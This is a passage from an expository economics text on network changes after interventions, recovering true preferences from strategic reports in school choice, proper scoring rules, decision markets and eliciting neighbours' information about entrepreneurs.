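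Net changes can also hide how much a network has been rearranged. *Identifying Socially Disruptive Policies* (2023) compares two of the Karnataka villages, one with microfinance and one without. The usual comparison of changes over time suggests that the programme reduced connections by about 1%. Using a method that allows for some links forming while others disappear, the paper finds that the programme prevented at least 4% of connections. With only one village of each kind, either figure could partly reflect other differences between the villages.

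### Measuring effects on a moving network

Researchers often use a network to work out how a programme's effects spread from the people who receive it to everyone else. If they use a network measured before the programme, they may attribute effects to relationships that no longer exist.

Suppose 200 households each exchange loans with one partner. A programme gives savings accounts to a random half of the partners, and having a partner with an account raises a household's spending by 10. Afterwards, 20 of the 100 households whose partner got an account switch to a partner without one, and 40 of the other 100 switch to a partner with one.

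| Original partner | Share whose current partner has an account | Average rise in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Got an account | 80% | 8 |
| Did not | 40% | 4 |

An analyst who assumes that the old network still holds compares 8 with 4 and concludes that a partner's account raises spending by 4. This is the effect of giving an account to someone's original partner, not the effect of having a partner with an account. It would also be a poor forecast for a larger programme. If everyone's partner had an account, spending would rise by 10, not 4, relative to no programme.

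Using the new network creates a different problem, because households that change partners may differ from the rest. Suppose 40 households in each group are good at finding partners with accounts and would have spent 5 more than the others anyway. Comparing households by their current partner would then give an estimated effect of 13.3.

Random assignment can solve this problem. Having an original partner who got an account raises spending by 4 and raises the share of households whose current partner has an account by 40 percentage points. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives the true effect of 10, whether or not households that are good at finding partners spend more. Economists call random assignment used this way an instrument. The method requires that an original partner's account affect a household only through its current partner. This would fail if, for example, a former partner still gave useful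 advice about saving.

Margherita Comola and Silvia Prina applied this idea to a field experiment in Nepal that gave a random subset of households in 19 villages access to a savings account (*The Interplay among Savings Accounts and Network-Based Financial Arrangements*, 2023). They recorded the informal loans and gifts between households before and after. An early version of their analysis, *Do Interventions Change the Network?* (2014), found that the accounts changed who exchanged money with whom, and used the random assignment as an instrument for those changes. Ignoring the changes would have led them to underestimate both how much households influenced one another and the programme's overall effect. The published article, *Treatment Effect Accounting for Network Changes* (2021), reaches the same conclusion.

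The bias can also be upward. Suppose each partner with an account raises a household's spending by 5, and every household with two such partners gains a third one. Spending then rises by 15, and an analyst who counts only two partners would estimate an effect of 7.5 per partner instead of 5.

Comola and Prina had few villages, so they relied on an explicit model of how links form and how households influence each other. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) contrasts this with the approach of Banerjee and colleagues, who had more villages and neighbourhoods and could therefore test explanations without assuming a particular form for either process.

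Online platforms face the same choice between an old network and a new one. *Experimentation on Endogenous Graphs* (Wang, Bakhitov and Coey, 2024) gives small examples of what can go wrong with the new one. One amounts to a shop that promotes an item with probability one half. A customer sees the item only if the shop promotes it, but spends $10 either way, so the promotion has no effect. A standard estimator counts only customers linked to an item and doubles their spending to allow for the 50% chance of promotion. Its estimate is $20 when the shop promotes the item and zero when it doesn't, because there is then no link to count, so the estimated effect averages $10.

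Their solution takes the links that the treatment cannot change and uses the random assignment across them as an instrument. It lets each person respond differently, and it estimates the effect of treating everyone instead of no one, which is what a platform usually wants to know before a launch. But it assumes that a link depends only on the treatment of the item or group at one end. In the Indian villages, links between two households that were both unlikely to borrow disappeared because of what other people did, so this assumption would have failed there.

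## Inferring true beliefs and preferences from strategic reports

An outsider can't tell from the contracts between an investor and two hedge funds whether the parties were honest. When all three misstate their beliefs in the earlier example, the investor claims to expect 3.5 and each fund −0.5. Parties who truly held those beliefs would have agreed on the same contracts and payments. Anyone who wants to recover true beliefs therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. They could assume that most people are honest, model how people misreport, or rely on a property that the final allocation should have even if the reports are false.

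### Treating distortion as outliers

Suppose an investor honestly expects a return of 5 and deals with 20 similar funds whose returns are uncorrelated. Each fund truly expects a return of 1. Eighteen say so and get contracts of 1.5, while the other two claim to expect −1 and get contracts of 1. An analyst who knows that the funds are alike and that most are honest can treat the 18 larger contracts as the result of honest reports and suspect the other two funds of misreporting.

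Jalan and Chakrabarti extend this idea to a whole network. Their learner is a newcomer who can see every contract and wants to know what the others believe before negotiating. They assume that each agent i has a short list of known features, xᵢ, and that these determine what agents expect from one another:

Mᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ

Here M is the matrix of true beliefs and B is a small unknown matrix. With 100 agents and two features, the four numbers in B determine all 10,000 entries of M. The learner can therefore estimate B from the honest agents and use it to work out what the others believe. The algorithm has five steps:

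1. Use the stability condition to turn the contract sizes into the sum of the two stated positions for each pair of agents.
2. Fit these sums to the agents' features by robust regression, which repeatedly sets aside the entries that fit worst and fits the rest again.
3. Mark the entries with the largest remaining errors.
4. Split the agents into two clusters according to who shares a marked entry with whom. A strategic agent should have marked entries with nearly everyone, and an honest agent only with strategic ones.
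5. Label as strategic the cluster whose size better fits the number of marked entries.

The learner must choose in advance how many entries to mark. If 10 of 100 agents are strategic, 1,900 of the 10,000 entries involve at least one of them, so the learner should mark 19%.

Jalan and Chakrabarti prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the estimated beliefs shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds of refitting. The result doesn't require strategic agents to play the equilibrium. They may know the features and choose any positions, including ones meant to mislead the learner. The main conditions are that strategic agents are a small enough share of the network and that the honest entries carry enough information about every feature. To identify the strategic agents exactly, the learner also needs each distortion to be large enough to stand out from the remaining error.

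The limit on strategic agents can be very strict. In one of the paper's examples, the only feature is which of two equally large communities an agent belongs to. If β is the share of entries that strategic agents affect, the guarantee requires

16β < 1/4 − β

so β must be below 1/68. Each strategic agent affects almost 2/n of the entries, so the guarantee covers at most n/136 strategic agents. That is ten in a network of 1,360, and not even one in a network of 100.

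The proof allows for the worst possible choice of strategic agents and positions, so the method may work well beyond this limit. But a coordinated minority can mislead a learner who trusts the majority of entries. Suppose each community has 50 agents, and one community contains all 15 strategic agents. They affect 1,275 of the 2,500 entries within that community, so if they shift all of these by the same amount, the false value is more common there than the true one.

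The simulations, which use 100 agents, are more encouraging. The strategic agents are chosen at random and play their equilibrium positions. In one set, 10 agents are strategic, more than 13 times what the two-community bound would allow. Jalan and Chakrabarti report that the error in estimated beliefs stays low even with many strategic agents, and that the method as a whole works best when there are few features and few strategic agents. However, the simulated beliefs follow the features exactly and the algorithm is given the number of strategic agents, advantages that a real newcomer would not have.

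Misreporting for gain is harder to handle than honest mistakes in recording a network. Candelaria and Ura (2020), in *Identification and Inference of Network Formation Games with Misclassified Links*, study trust networks in villages in southern India, where a survey may miss some relationships. They assume that the chance of a recording error depends only on whether the link exists. Even when they allow for error rates of up to 50%, their confidence intervals are at most 50% longer than intervals computed without accounting for errors. A negotiator's misstatement doesn't fit their assumption, because its size depends on what the negotiator believes and who the other party is.

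### What a school list leaves out

The honest-majority approach doesn't help when most people have a reason to misreport. This can happen in cities where families rank schools and a central system assigns the places. Under the Boston mechanism, also known as immediate acceptance, each school first admits children whose families listed it first, using a lottery if there are too many, and only then considers those who listed it second. A family that misses its first choice may therefore find its second choice already full.

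Suppose 120 families all prefer Ash to Birch and Birch to Cedar, but differ in how much they like Birch.

| School | Places | Value to 60 keen families | Value to 60 flexible families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Birch | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Cedar | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If the keen families list Ash first and the flexible ones list Birch first, Ash admits half of its applicants, Birch admits five sixths, and both schools are full. No family would gain by changing its list. A flexible family expects 8 × 5/6, or 6.7, from listing Birch first and would expect 4.9 from listing Ash first. A keen family expects 5 from listing Ash first and would expect 3.3 from listing Birch first.

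An analyst who read these lists as true preferences would conclude that half the families like Birch best, when none do. The school district could report that 67% of children got their first choice, although only 25% got the school they wanted most. If it used the lists to decide which school to expand, it would treat Ash and Birch as equally popular.

Strategic lists can still improve the allocation. In this example, all the places at Ash go to keen families, who would lose most by going to Birch. Under deferred acceptance, a mechanism in which families cannot gain by misranking schools, everyone would list Ash first, a lottery would assign its places, and the average value would fall from 5.83 to 5. Whether a real district would gain or lose by switching depends on how strongly families hold their preferences, so researchers need to recover those preferences from the lists.

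Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, inferred families' true preferences from five years of kindergarten admissions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The system had 13 schools and about 400 applicants a year, and families could list up to three schools. Cambridge gave children priority at the two schools nearest their home. This priority counted only against others who had listed the school in the same position, so it was most useful at the school the family listed first.

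They began by testing whether families responded to this incentive. Families on either side of the line where priority ends live almost equally far from the school, so truthful lists should look much the same on both sides. But the chance that a family listed a school first fell by 5.75 percentage points where priority ended. Among higher-income families, whose children did not qualify for subsidised lunches, the drop at the most competitive schools was 11 points. There was no drop between a family's nearest and second-nearest schools, where priority doesn't change.

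Agarwal and Somaini found no sign, in house prices or in where families lived, that families had chosen their homes to get priority at a school they liked. The test is good evidence that some families list schools strategically, but it doesn't show that all of them do, or that they do it well.

### Reading a list as a choice among chances

Agarwal and Somaini treat each list as a choice among sets of admission chances. In the Ash and Birch example, listing Ash first gives a one-half chance of Ash and listing Birch first gives a five-sixths chance of Birch. A family that understands this and lists Birch first must satisfy

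(5/6) · value of Birch ≥ (1/2) · value of Ash

so Birch is worth at least 60% as much to it as Ash. This is a weaker conclusion than that the family prefers Birch, but it is correct. With 13 schools and up to three choices there are 1,885 possible lists, and a family's actual list has to be at least as good for it as each of the others.

The analyst first needs to know the chances of admission to each school that any list would give any applicant. Agarwal and Somaini draw applicants at random from the real data, run the assignment, record the cutoff at each school and repeat this 1,000 times. They calculate the chances from these cutoffs, then estimate the distribution of families' values for the schools that best explains the submitted lists.

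Differences in distance help to identify this distribution. Suppose the values in the example are in miles, so that moving a family one mile further from Ash reduces its value for Ash by one. The family will then list Birch first if it values Birch at 5.4 or more, rather than 6 or more. The rise in the share of families who list Birch first equals the share who value it between 5.4 and 6. This works only if families who live further from a school don't also differ in unrecorded tastes. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the field, describes Agarwal and Somaini's method as the dominant approach for systems that reward strategic lists.

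The next table gives estimates for higher-income families at four Cambridge schools. The values are in miles relative to the average school and exclude the distance to each school.

| School | Chance if listed first | Chance if listed second | Value if lists are truthful | Value if lists are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham & Parks | 22% | 0% | 1.29 | 1.93 |
| Haggerty | 45% | 5% | 1.39 | 1.45 |
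| Baldwin | 49% | 3% | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| King Open | 100% | 89% | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Reading the lists as truthful makes Graham & Parks look less attractive than Haggerty, because many families who wanted Graham & Parks didn't risk their first choice on it. Under the strategic model, about a third of higher-income families like it best, but only a fifth list it first. But lower-income families competed for separate places and could usually get in, yet few applied, so the strategic model lowers the school's estimated value to them from 0.40 to −0.20.

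Across all families, 83% of children got the school they listed first, but only 72% got their true favourite. Switching to deferred acceptance would gain the average child the equivalent of 0.065 miles if the lists are truthful, but would lose them the equivalent of 0.08 miles if families are strategic and know their chances.

Both figures are small, and the estimated loss shrinks when families are less well informed. It is about 0.03 miles if they base their beliefs on the previous year, or if they don't know how priorities and reserved places affect their own chances. Agarwal and Somaini also estimate a model in which some families are truthful and others strategic. They classify 36% as truthful, and even these families do slightly better under the existing system, because strategic families avoid the popular schools and leave more places there for families who rank them first.

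### When families misjudge their chances

A flexible family in the Ash and Birch example might think it has a 60% chance of getting into Birch if Ash rejects it. It would then expect 7.4 from listing Ash first and Birch second, compared with 6.7 from listing Birch first. In fact Birch would be full, so the true expected value of listing Ash first would be 4.9. An analyst who assumed that the family knew its chances would mistake its error about admissions for a strong preference for Ash, and would infer that Birch is worth less than 6 to the family when the true value is 8.

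In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) interviewed 417 households in New Haven, Connecticut, whose children were about to choose a high school, and linked their answers to the district's records. New Haven used the Boston mechanism for one of the two groups of families and a close variant for the other.

Families' estimates of their admission chances were wrong by an average of 37 percentage points. Fewer families correctly described key features of the system than would have by guessing. Like the family in the example, they underestimated how much listing a school lower would hurt their chances.

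Many families acted strategically on these mistaken beliefs. About 32% listed a school other than their favourite first, and those with only a weak preference for their favourite were more likely to do so. Among families with the same true chances, the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to list their favourite first than the least optimistic quarter. True chances made no difference to this choice among families with the same beliefs. This is strong evidence that analysts need to know what families believe, and that accurate admission chances are a poor substitute.

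The survey couldn't ask about every possible list, so Kapor and colleagues model the remaining beliefs. They assume that a family's belief about how close its child is to each school's cutoff equals the truth plus an error. The error depends on the child's priority, the school's position on the list, the family's general optimism, and how far the family misjudges demand for that school. They then estimate preferences much as Agarwal and Somaini do, but use these beliefs instead of the true admission chances.

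| Policy compared with the existing system | Change in average welfare, in miles per trip |
|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, using the survey of beliefs | +3.9 |
| Deferred acceptance, assuming accurate beliefs | −1.8 |
| Existing system, if every family learned its true chances | +4.5 |

An analyst who had only the lists would have advised New Haven to keep its system, while the survey data support replacing it with deferred acceptance. The last row suggests that the problem is mainly families' mistaken beliefs about their chances, since the existing system would do slightly better than deferred acceptance if those beliefs were accurate. But families who had used the district's information resources were no more accurate than others, so the district would probably have to inform families in a different way. The estimated gains from deferred acceptance were larger for poorer families.

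These results don't show that the Cambridge estimates are wrong, because nobody surveyed Cambridge families about their beliefs. Cambridge published its rules and had used them for several years, and its families were choosing kindergartens, not high schools. But New Haven's system was also long established, so years of use don't guarantee that families understand the rules.

### Using only the final match

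Even under a mechanism where misranking schools can't help a family, the family may leave out a school it doesn't expect to get into. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues find in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that beliefs about admission chances still affect outcomes under such mechanisms, because they influence how families search for schools. The lists may therefore be incomplete even if no family is trying to manipulate its assignment.

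*Beyond Truth-Telling* (2019), by Gabrielle Fack, Julien Grenet and Yinghua He, proposes a way to estimate preferences without assuming that such lists are truthful. The method assumes that the final match is stable, meaning that each student attends their favourite among the schools that would have admitted them. The analyst needs to know which schools those were, for example from exam scores and cutoffs, but doesn't need to model how students chose their lists.

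Suppose the school Ash admits students who score at least 80 and the school Birch admits those who score at least 60. One hundred students score at least 80, and another hundred score at least 60 but below 80. In each group, 80% prefer Ash. The high scorers list the schools truthfully, but half of the lower scorers who prefer Ash leave it out because they expect to be rejected. Ash then comes ahead of Birch on 120 of the 200 lists, so taking the lists at face value would put the share who prefer Ash at only 60%. The stability method uses only the students who could have attended either school. Of these 100 students, 80 go to Ash, which gives the correct figure of 80%.

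The method uses less of the data. It provides no information about whether lower scorers prefer Ash, so the analyst has to assume that they have the same tastes as high scorers with similar recorded characteristics. If only 60% of the lower scorers preferred Ash, the true share would be 70%, but the estimate would still be 80%.

Comparing the two estimates can test whether students reported truthfully. If they did, both methods should give similar answers, and the one that uses the full lists would be more precise. A gap as large as 60% versus 80% is evidence that some students left out schools they wanted, if the match is stable and tastes don't vary with scores.

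Stability is a poor assumption under the Boston mechanism. In the earlier example, all 50 children at Birch would rather be at Ash. If each child has a single lottery number, about 30 of them have a better number than at least one child Ash admitted. An analyst who assumed stability would wrongly conclude that these 30 prefer Birch. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that such cases were rare in Cambridge, affecting about 2.5% of students if families knew their chances and nearly 8% if families listed schools truthfully.

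Researchers have also tried weaker assumptions. Agarwal and Somaini describe how Yinghua He, studying Beijing, assumes only that families avoid lists that are never better than some alternative. Sam Hwang uses simple rules of behaviour to bound preferences. In the Ash and Birch example, one might assume only that nobody lists the harder school first unless they prefer it. The lists would then show that between 50% and 100% of families prefer Ash to Birch. This range includes the truth, but it is too wide to show whether Ash is much more popular.

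### What the reports alone cannot check

| Approach | What it needs besides the reports | What the reports cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Treat distortions as outliers | Agents' features and a limit on how many are strategic | That honest agents with the same features have the same beliefs |
| Model the strategy | The assignment rules and people's beliefs about their chances | That people hold those beliefs and choose the best list given them |
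| Use stability | Which schools would have admitted each student | That nobody missed a school they preferred and could have attended |

With the outlier approach, an honest agent with an unusual belief looks the same as a strategic one. A fund that truly expected −1 would get the same contract as a fund that expected 1 and claimed −1. The approach can also miss a strategic agent. If the investor alone were strategic and claimed to expect 3, all 20 contracts would shrink from 1.5 to 1 and none would stand out. The learner could detect this only by comparing the investor with similar investors elsewhere in the network.

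Agarwal and Somaini prove that, in systems like the one in Cambridge, any list that gives some chance at every school on it is the best list for some set of preferences. A mistaken family can therefore look like a family with unusual tastes, so the approach that models strategy is not validated by the finding that 97.3% of the Cambridge lists were consistent with families making the best choice. In a typical year, about 60 higher-income families listed Graham & Parks second, where they had almost no chance of getting in. Under the strategic model, such choices imply that families disliked the remaining schools, and the resulting estimate is that about half of all applicants preferred at most two schools to going without an assigned place. Some of those families may instead not have known that a second choice was hopeless.

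Surveys can help separate mistakes from tastes, as in New Haven, and so can experiments in which researchers assign the preferences. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) assigns preferences to parents, so researchers can see any difference between those preferences and the list a parent submits. Few parents used the subtle strategy of keeping their favourite school first but moving a popular school they didn't want into second or third place. Such experiments can show which mistakes and strategies are common, but not what a particular family in New Haven or Cambridge wanted.

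Stability is difficult to check because deferred acceptance always produces a match that is stable according to the submitted lists, whether or not the lists are true. Suppose a student with a score of 82 prefers Ash but expects its cutoff to be 85, so she lists only Birch. The cutoff turns out to be 80, so Ash would have taken her, but she goes to Birch. Her list, score and school are the same as those of a student who prefers Birch.

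## Paying for honest beliefs when the report affects the decision

We can't tell from reports alone whether people were honest, but we can sometimes use later events to encourage honesty. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, a decision maker can wait to see whether it rains and base the forecaster's pay on both the forecast and the weather, so that an honest forecast earns the most on average.

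### A payment that rewards honesty

A scoring rule pays for a probability forecast based on what happens. It is proper if no forecast has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected payment. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, note that a flat fee of $5 is proper but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

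The best-known strictly proper rule is quadratic. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reported probability. The rule pays

B · [1 − (r − y)²]

where B sets the scale of the payment. For someone whose true belief is p, the expected value of (r − y)² is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected payment is highest at r = p. Any other report lowers the expected payment by B · (r − p)². If B is $100, someone who believes the probability is 30% but reports 50% loses $4 on average.

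### When the reporter wants a particular decision

Suppose a company will open a branch in a town if its adviser puts the chance that the town will grow at 50% or more. The adviser believes 30% but would earn fees from the new branch. Saying 50% costs the adviser 0.04B, so any fee above that makes the lie worthwhile. More generally, if the branch is worth G to the adviser, it pays to exaggerate whenever

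0.5 − p < √(G/B)

The right-hand side is a manipulation buffer. If G is $10 and B is $100, the buffer is 0.32, so an adviser whose true belief is between 18% and 50% will report 50%. Larger payments reduce the buffer slowly, and the company would have to raise B to $4,000 to cut it to 0.05.

The company could instead raise the threshold to 82%, much as Bong's decision maker raises a cutoff. It would then open the branch exactly when the adviser truly believes 50% or more, although many of the reports would be false. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier proposes compensating experts when the decision goes against them. An adviser who gets $10 if the branch doesn't open no longer cares about the decision, so the scoring rule again rewards honest reports.

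Both remedies require the company to know the size of the adviser's stake. If the stake is really $13, compensation of $10 leaves a buffer of 0.17. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, for example that opening the branch doesn't affect whether the town grows.

### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

A company choosing between solar and wind energy wants to know how likely each is to make a profit. Whichever it chooses, it will never learn how the other would have turned out.

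In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for such choices. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action, and each expert earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. The organiser cancels payments for actions not taken. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that experts can therefore distort the forecasts for those actions at no cost.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this destroys the incentive to be honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert who is the last to make a forecast:

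| | Current forecast of a profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

The company will choose solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 33%, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. With B at $100, the expert then expects to earn $11 for correcting the solar forecast.

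The same problem can arise with only one expert. Suppose the expert believes that wind has a 50% chance of making a profit and solar has a 10% chance. An honest forecast earns the expert $75 on average if the company chooses wind and $91 if it chooses solar, because an event with a 10% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The expert therefore gains by understating wind's chance of a profit so that the company chooses solar.

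Othman and Sandholm's result covers every rule that uses the forecasts to pick an action with certainty. The company never sees the outcome of a rejected action, so it can't reward an expert for predicting that outcome accurately. Two experts whose beliefs differ only about that action could do best by giving the same report, which can't be honest for both of them.

### Giving every action a chance

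The remedy that Chen, Kash and colleagues propose is to give every action some chance and divide the score by that chance. Write R(a) for the probability that the company takes action a, and S(a) for the expected score of the forecast about a if it does. The expert's expected payment is

Σ R(a) · S(a)/R(a) = Σ S(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by steering the decision. Suppose the company takes the action that looks better with 95% probability and the other with 5%. The expert expects $11 for correcting the solar forecast whichever action the company is likely to take, and calling wind hopeless would now cost the expert $16 on average.

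Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more, students have reason to work on all of them. The researchers also prove that a decision market can't guarantee an incentive to report honestly unless every action has some chance of being chosen.

The company must therefore be willing to choose an action it believes is worse. Suppose a profit would be worth $10 million. The next table shows the company's average loss from sometimes choosing solar, and what the expert receives or owes for the solar correction when the company chooses solar.

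| Chance of choosing solar | Company's average loss | Expert's payment if solar makes a loss | Expert's payment if solar makes a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33,000 | +$667 | −$667 |
| 1% | $6,700 | +$3,333 | −$3,333 |
| 0.1% | $670 | +$33,333 | −$33,333 |

The expert's average payment is $11 in every row. The payments become more volatile as bad decisions become rarer, and few experts would risk owing $33,333 to earn an average of $11. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would move the market organiser's risk to a third party, but the scheme doesn't protect the experts.

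As with lotteries that deter gaming, the company will be tempted to abandon the draw once it has the reports. If experts expect this, they face the same incentives as in Hanson's market.

Some designs avoid random decisions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. The company might ask for forecasts of wind speed and sunshine, which it can measure no matter what it builds. This method works only as well as the proxies predict profits.

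Chen, Kash and colleagues also consider asking a single expert only for a recommendation. An expert who receives 1% of the profits does best to recommend the action with the highest expected profit. But the company doesn't learn how likely that action is to succeed, and an expert who owns shares in a solar firm might still recommend solar.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect an event directly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast r, and the chance of a run becomes

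f(r) = r − 1.5 · (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the chance of a run that they produce. With B at $100, the quadratic rule pays an average of $91, $76 and $91 for them, respectively. But a forecast of 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and pays an average of $94.60, more than any other forecast pays. The best-paid forecast is therefore false, and it makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

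Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way in some situations, even when only one honest forecast exists. If there are two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a designer can choose a rule that makes the best-paid forecast as close to honest as desired. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this in general. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

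One response is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might react. Suppose a government will impose social distancing if a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many infections. Many infections are certain without distancing, and distancing is sure to prevent them. No single forecast can then be right, but the forecaster can still correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

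In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show that such forecasts have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction. But ordinary scoring rules don't guarantee honesty. Only one of the two reactions will happen, so the forecaster faces the same temptation as the energy expert.

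### What neighbours know about one another

Lenders and governments often want to know something that nobody can check even afterwards, such as how much a particular shopkeeper would gain from a grant. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested whether neighbours know this and whether they will say so honestly. Their experiment took place in Amravati, a city of about 550,000 people in India, and had four stages:

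1. The researchers surveyed 1,345 people who ran very small businesses, with at most $1,000 of capital and no permanent paid staff. They put them into 274 groups of near neighbours, mostly of five people.
2. They invited one group at a time to a town hall. Behind a screen, with only a surveyor present, each person ranked everyone in the group, including themselves, by how much a $100 grant would raise their monthly profits. They then ranked the group on other things, such as income, assets and future profits.
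3. A lottery gave the $100 grants to a third of the participants. Each person started with 20 tickets.
4. The researchers surveyed the businesses again over the following months.

A lottery chose the winners, so comparing winners with losers at each rank shows whether the rankings predicted the effect of a grant. The table gives the estimated monthly gain as a percentage of the grant.

| Neighbours' ranking | Household income | Business profits |
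|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −7% | 3% |
| Middle third | 0% | 4% |
| Top third | 30% | 24% |
| Everyone | 9% | 11% |

Only the top third clearly gained. Some of their gain came from working about ten more hours a week, but their return was still about 23% a month after subtracting the estimated value of their time. Owners reported their own incomes and profits, so those who exaggerate their success could bias the results. Exaggeration is a less likely explanation, however, because the rankings predicted gains about equally well after Hussam and colleagues controlled for initial income, profits and other characteristics.

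A lender could also predict gains from survey data on education, assets and past profits. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, Masetto and Ubfal (2023) replicated the main findings but discovered a coding error in the comparison between survey data and neighbours' rankings. After correcting it, they found that the top third chosen from survey data had a 26% return in profits, slightly above the 24% for the top third chosen by neighbours. Using both sources raised the return to 38%. For income, the improvement from adding the rankings could be due to chance.

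*Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) reports early evidence from Ghana that business owners who meet through a support programme also learn things about one another that could improve targeting.

### When the grants depended on the rankings

Hussam and colleagues told a random half of the groups that, on some questions, the person with the highest average rank would get extra lottery tickets, but didn't say how many. The winner got one ticket per question, which in a group of five with one grant raises a person's chance of winning the grant from 20% to 20.8%.

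Accuracy here means how many percentiles a person's true position rose for each percentile they rose in the neighbours' ranking. For a single neighbour's ranking, accuracy was 0.164 without extra tickets and 0.108 with them, a fall of 34%. Averaging the neighbours' rankings improved accuracy, but it was still 30% lower with extra tickets (0.166, against 0.237 without), a difference that is only marginally significant.

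People tended to favour relatives and close friends. Some may also have wanted to help poorer neighbours, since the extra tickets went to whoever the group ranked richest. Hussam and colleagues couldn't measure this motive separately, but it wouldn't explain why people favoured relatives.

The researchers also randomly varied whether people earned money for truthful answers and whether the rest of the group would see their rankings. With the extra tickets, these variations made eight versions of the exercise, with about 34 groups in each.

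- Without extra tickets, either payments or public rankings roughly doubled the accuracy of what people said about others.
- With extra tickets, payments more than doubled accuracy when rankings were private, raising it by 0.14 with a standard error of 0.08. Public rankings made no significant difference.
- Combining payments with public rankings worked less well than their separate effects would suggest.
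- Neither measure made people's rankings of themselves more accurate.

Averaged over public and private groups, payments raised accuracy by 0.09 when extra tickets were at stake. This increase is about enough to undo the distortion, but it is just short of statistical significance.

Payments may have worked partly by making people think harder, since they also raised accuracy when no tickets were at stake. The paid groups, unlike the unpaid ones, also had to predict one another's answers, and this alone could have made them more careful. But payments also reduced favouritism towards relatives and friends, which suggests that people answered more honestly too.

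A larger gap is that the most useful ranking, of who would gain most from a grant, never affected anyone's chance of winning. The researchers asked for it before mentioning extra tickets because the sample was only just large enough to test how well the ranking predicted gains when nobody had a reason to lie. The experiment shows that neighbours know who would gain and suggests that payments can offset distortion on other questions, but it doesn't show that neighbours would rank gains honestly if grants depended on the ranking.

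The payments were small, averaging 25 rupees per person per question. Payments for the ranking of gains totalled 17,000 rupees, or about 38 rupees for each of 450 grants. A programme that gave the whole 6,000-rupee grant to the top-ranked person would give people a much stronger reason to lie than one extra ticket did, and might have to pay much more for honest answers.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

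Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2021) used the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a method by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes that compares people's answers with one another, because nobody can check how much one shopkeeper gained from a grant. *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* gives the formula.

Suppose Asha, Bina and Chand each say whether Devi would use a grant well, and each also forecasts how likely the others are to say yes. Asha's payment has two parts, and both use the quadratic rule:

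1. The first scores Asha's forecast against Chand's answer.
2. The second takes Bina's forecast, moves it up by a fixed amount if Asha says yes or down by the same amount if she says no, and scores the result against Chand's answer.

The first part gives Asha a reason to forecast honestly, and the second gives her a reason to answer honestly, because she knows something Bina doesn't. Suppose half of all shopkeepers would use a grant well, each neighbour's impression is right 80% of the time, and Bina and Chand are honest. Bina will forecast a 68% chance that Chand says yes if her impression of Devi is good, and 32% if it is bad.

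| Asha's impression | Bina's forecast | Chance that Chand says yes, given both impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 68% | 76% |
| Good | 32% | 50% |
| Bad | 68% | 50% |
| Bad | 32% | 24% |

If Asha's impression is good, Bina's forecast is too low in either case, so Asha wants to move it up and says yes. If her impression is bad, the forecast is too high and she says no. When each part pays at most 1 and the adjustment is 30 percentage points, an honest answer earns Asha 0.14 more on average than a false one, and nobody has to find out what Devi would do with the money.

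In Amravati, the researchers treated each ranking of five people as 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given person ranked highest. People gave their forecasts by dividing 20 coins among the possible ranks.

### Agreed answers, different views and dislike of risk

The argument for honesty assumes that the others are honest. Suppose instead that everyone says yes about everybody and forecasts that all the others will too. The forecasts are then correct, and Asha gains nothing by answering differently, because moving Bina's forecast of 100% up or down costs Asha the same. This is also an equilibrium, and in the example it pays each person 1.91, compared with an average of 1.54 when everyone is honest.

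People cannot rank everyone first, but a group could still agree on an order beforehand. The researchers guarded against this with the screens and by not telling people in advance what the meeting was about. A lender who used the method every year could not keep the meeting's purpose secret, so neighbours could agree to take turns at the top and collect both the grants and the payments for honesty.

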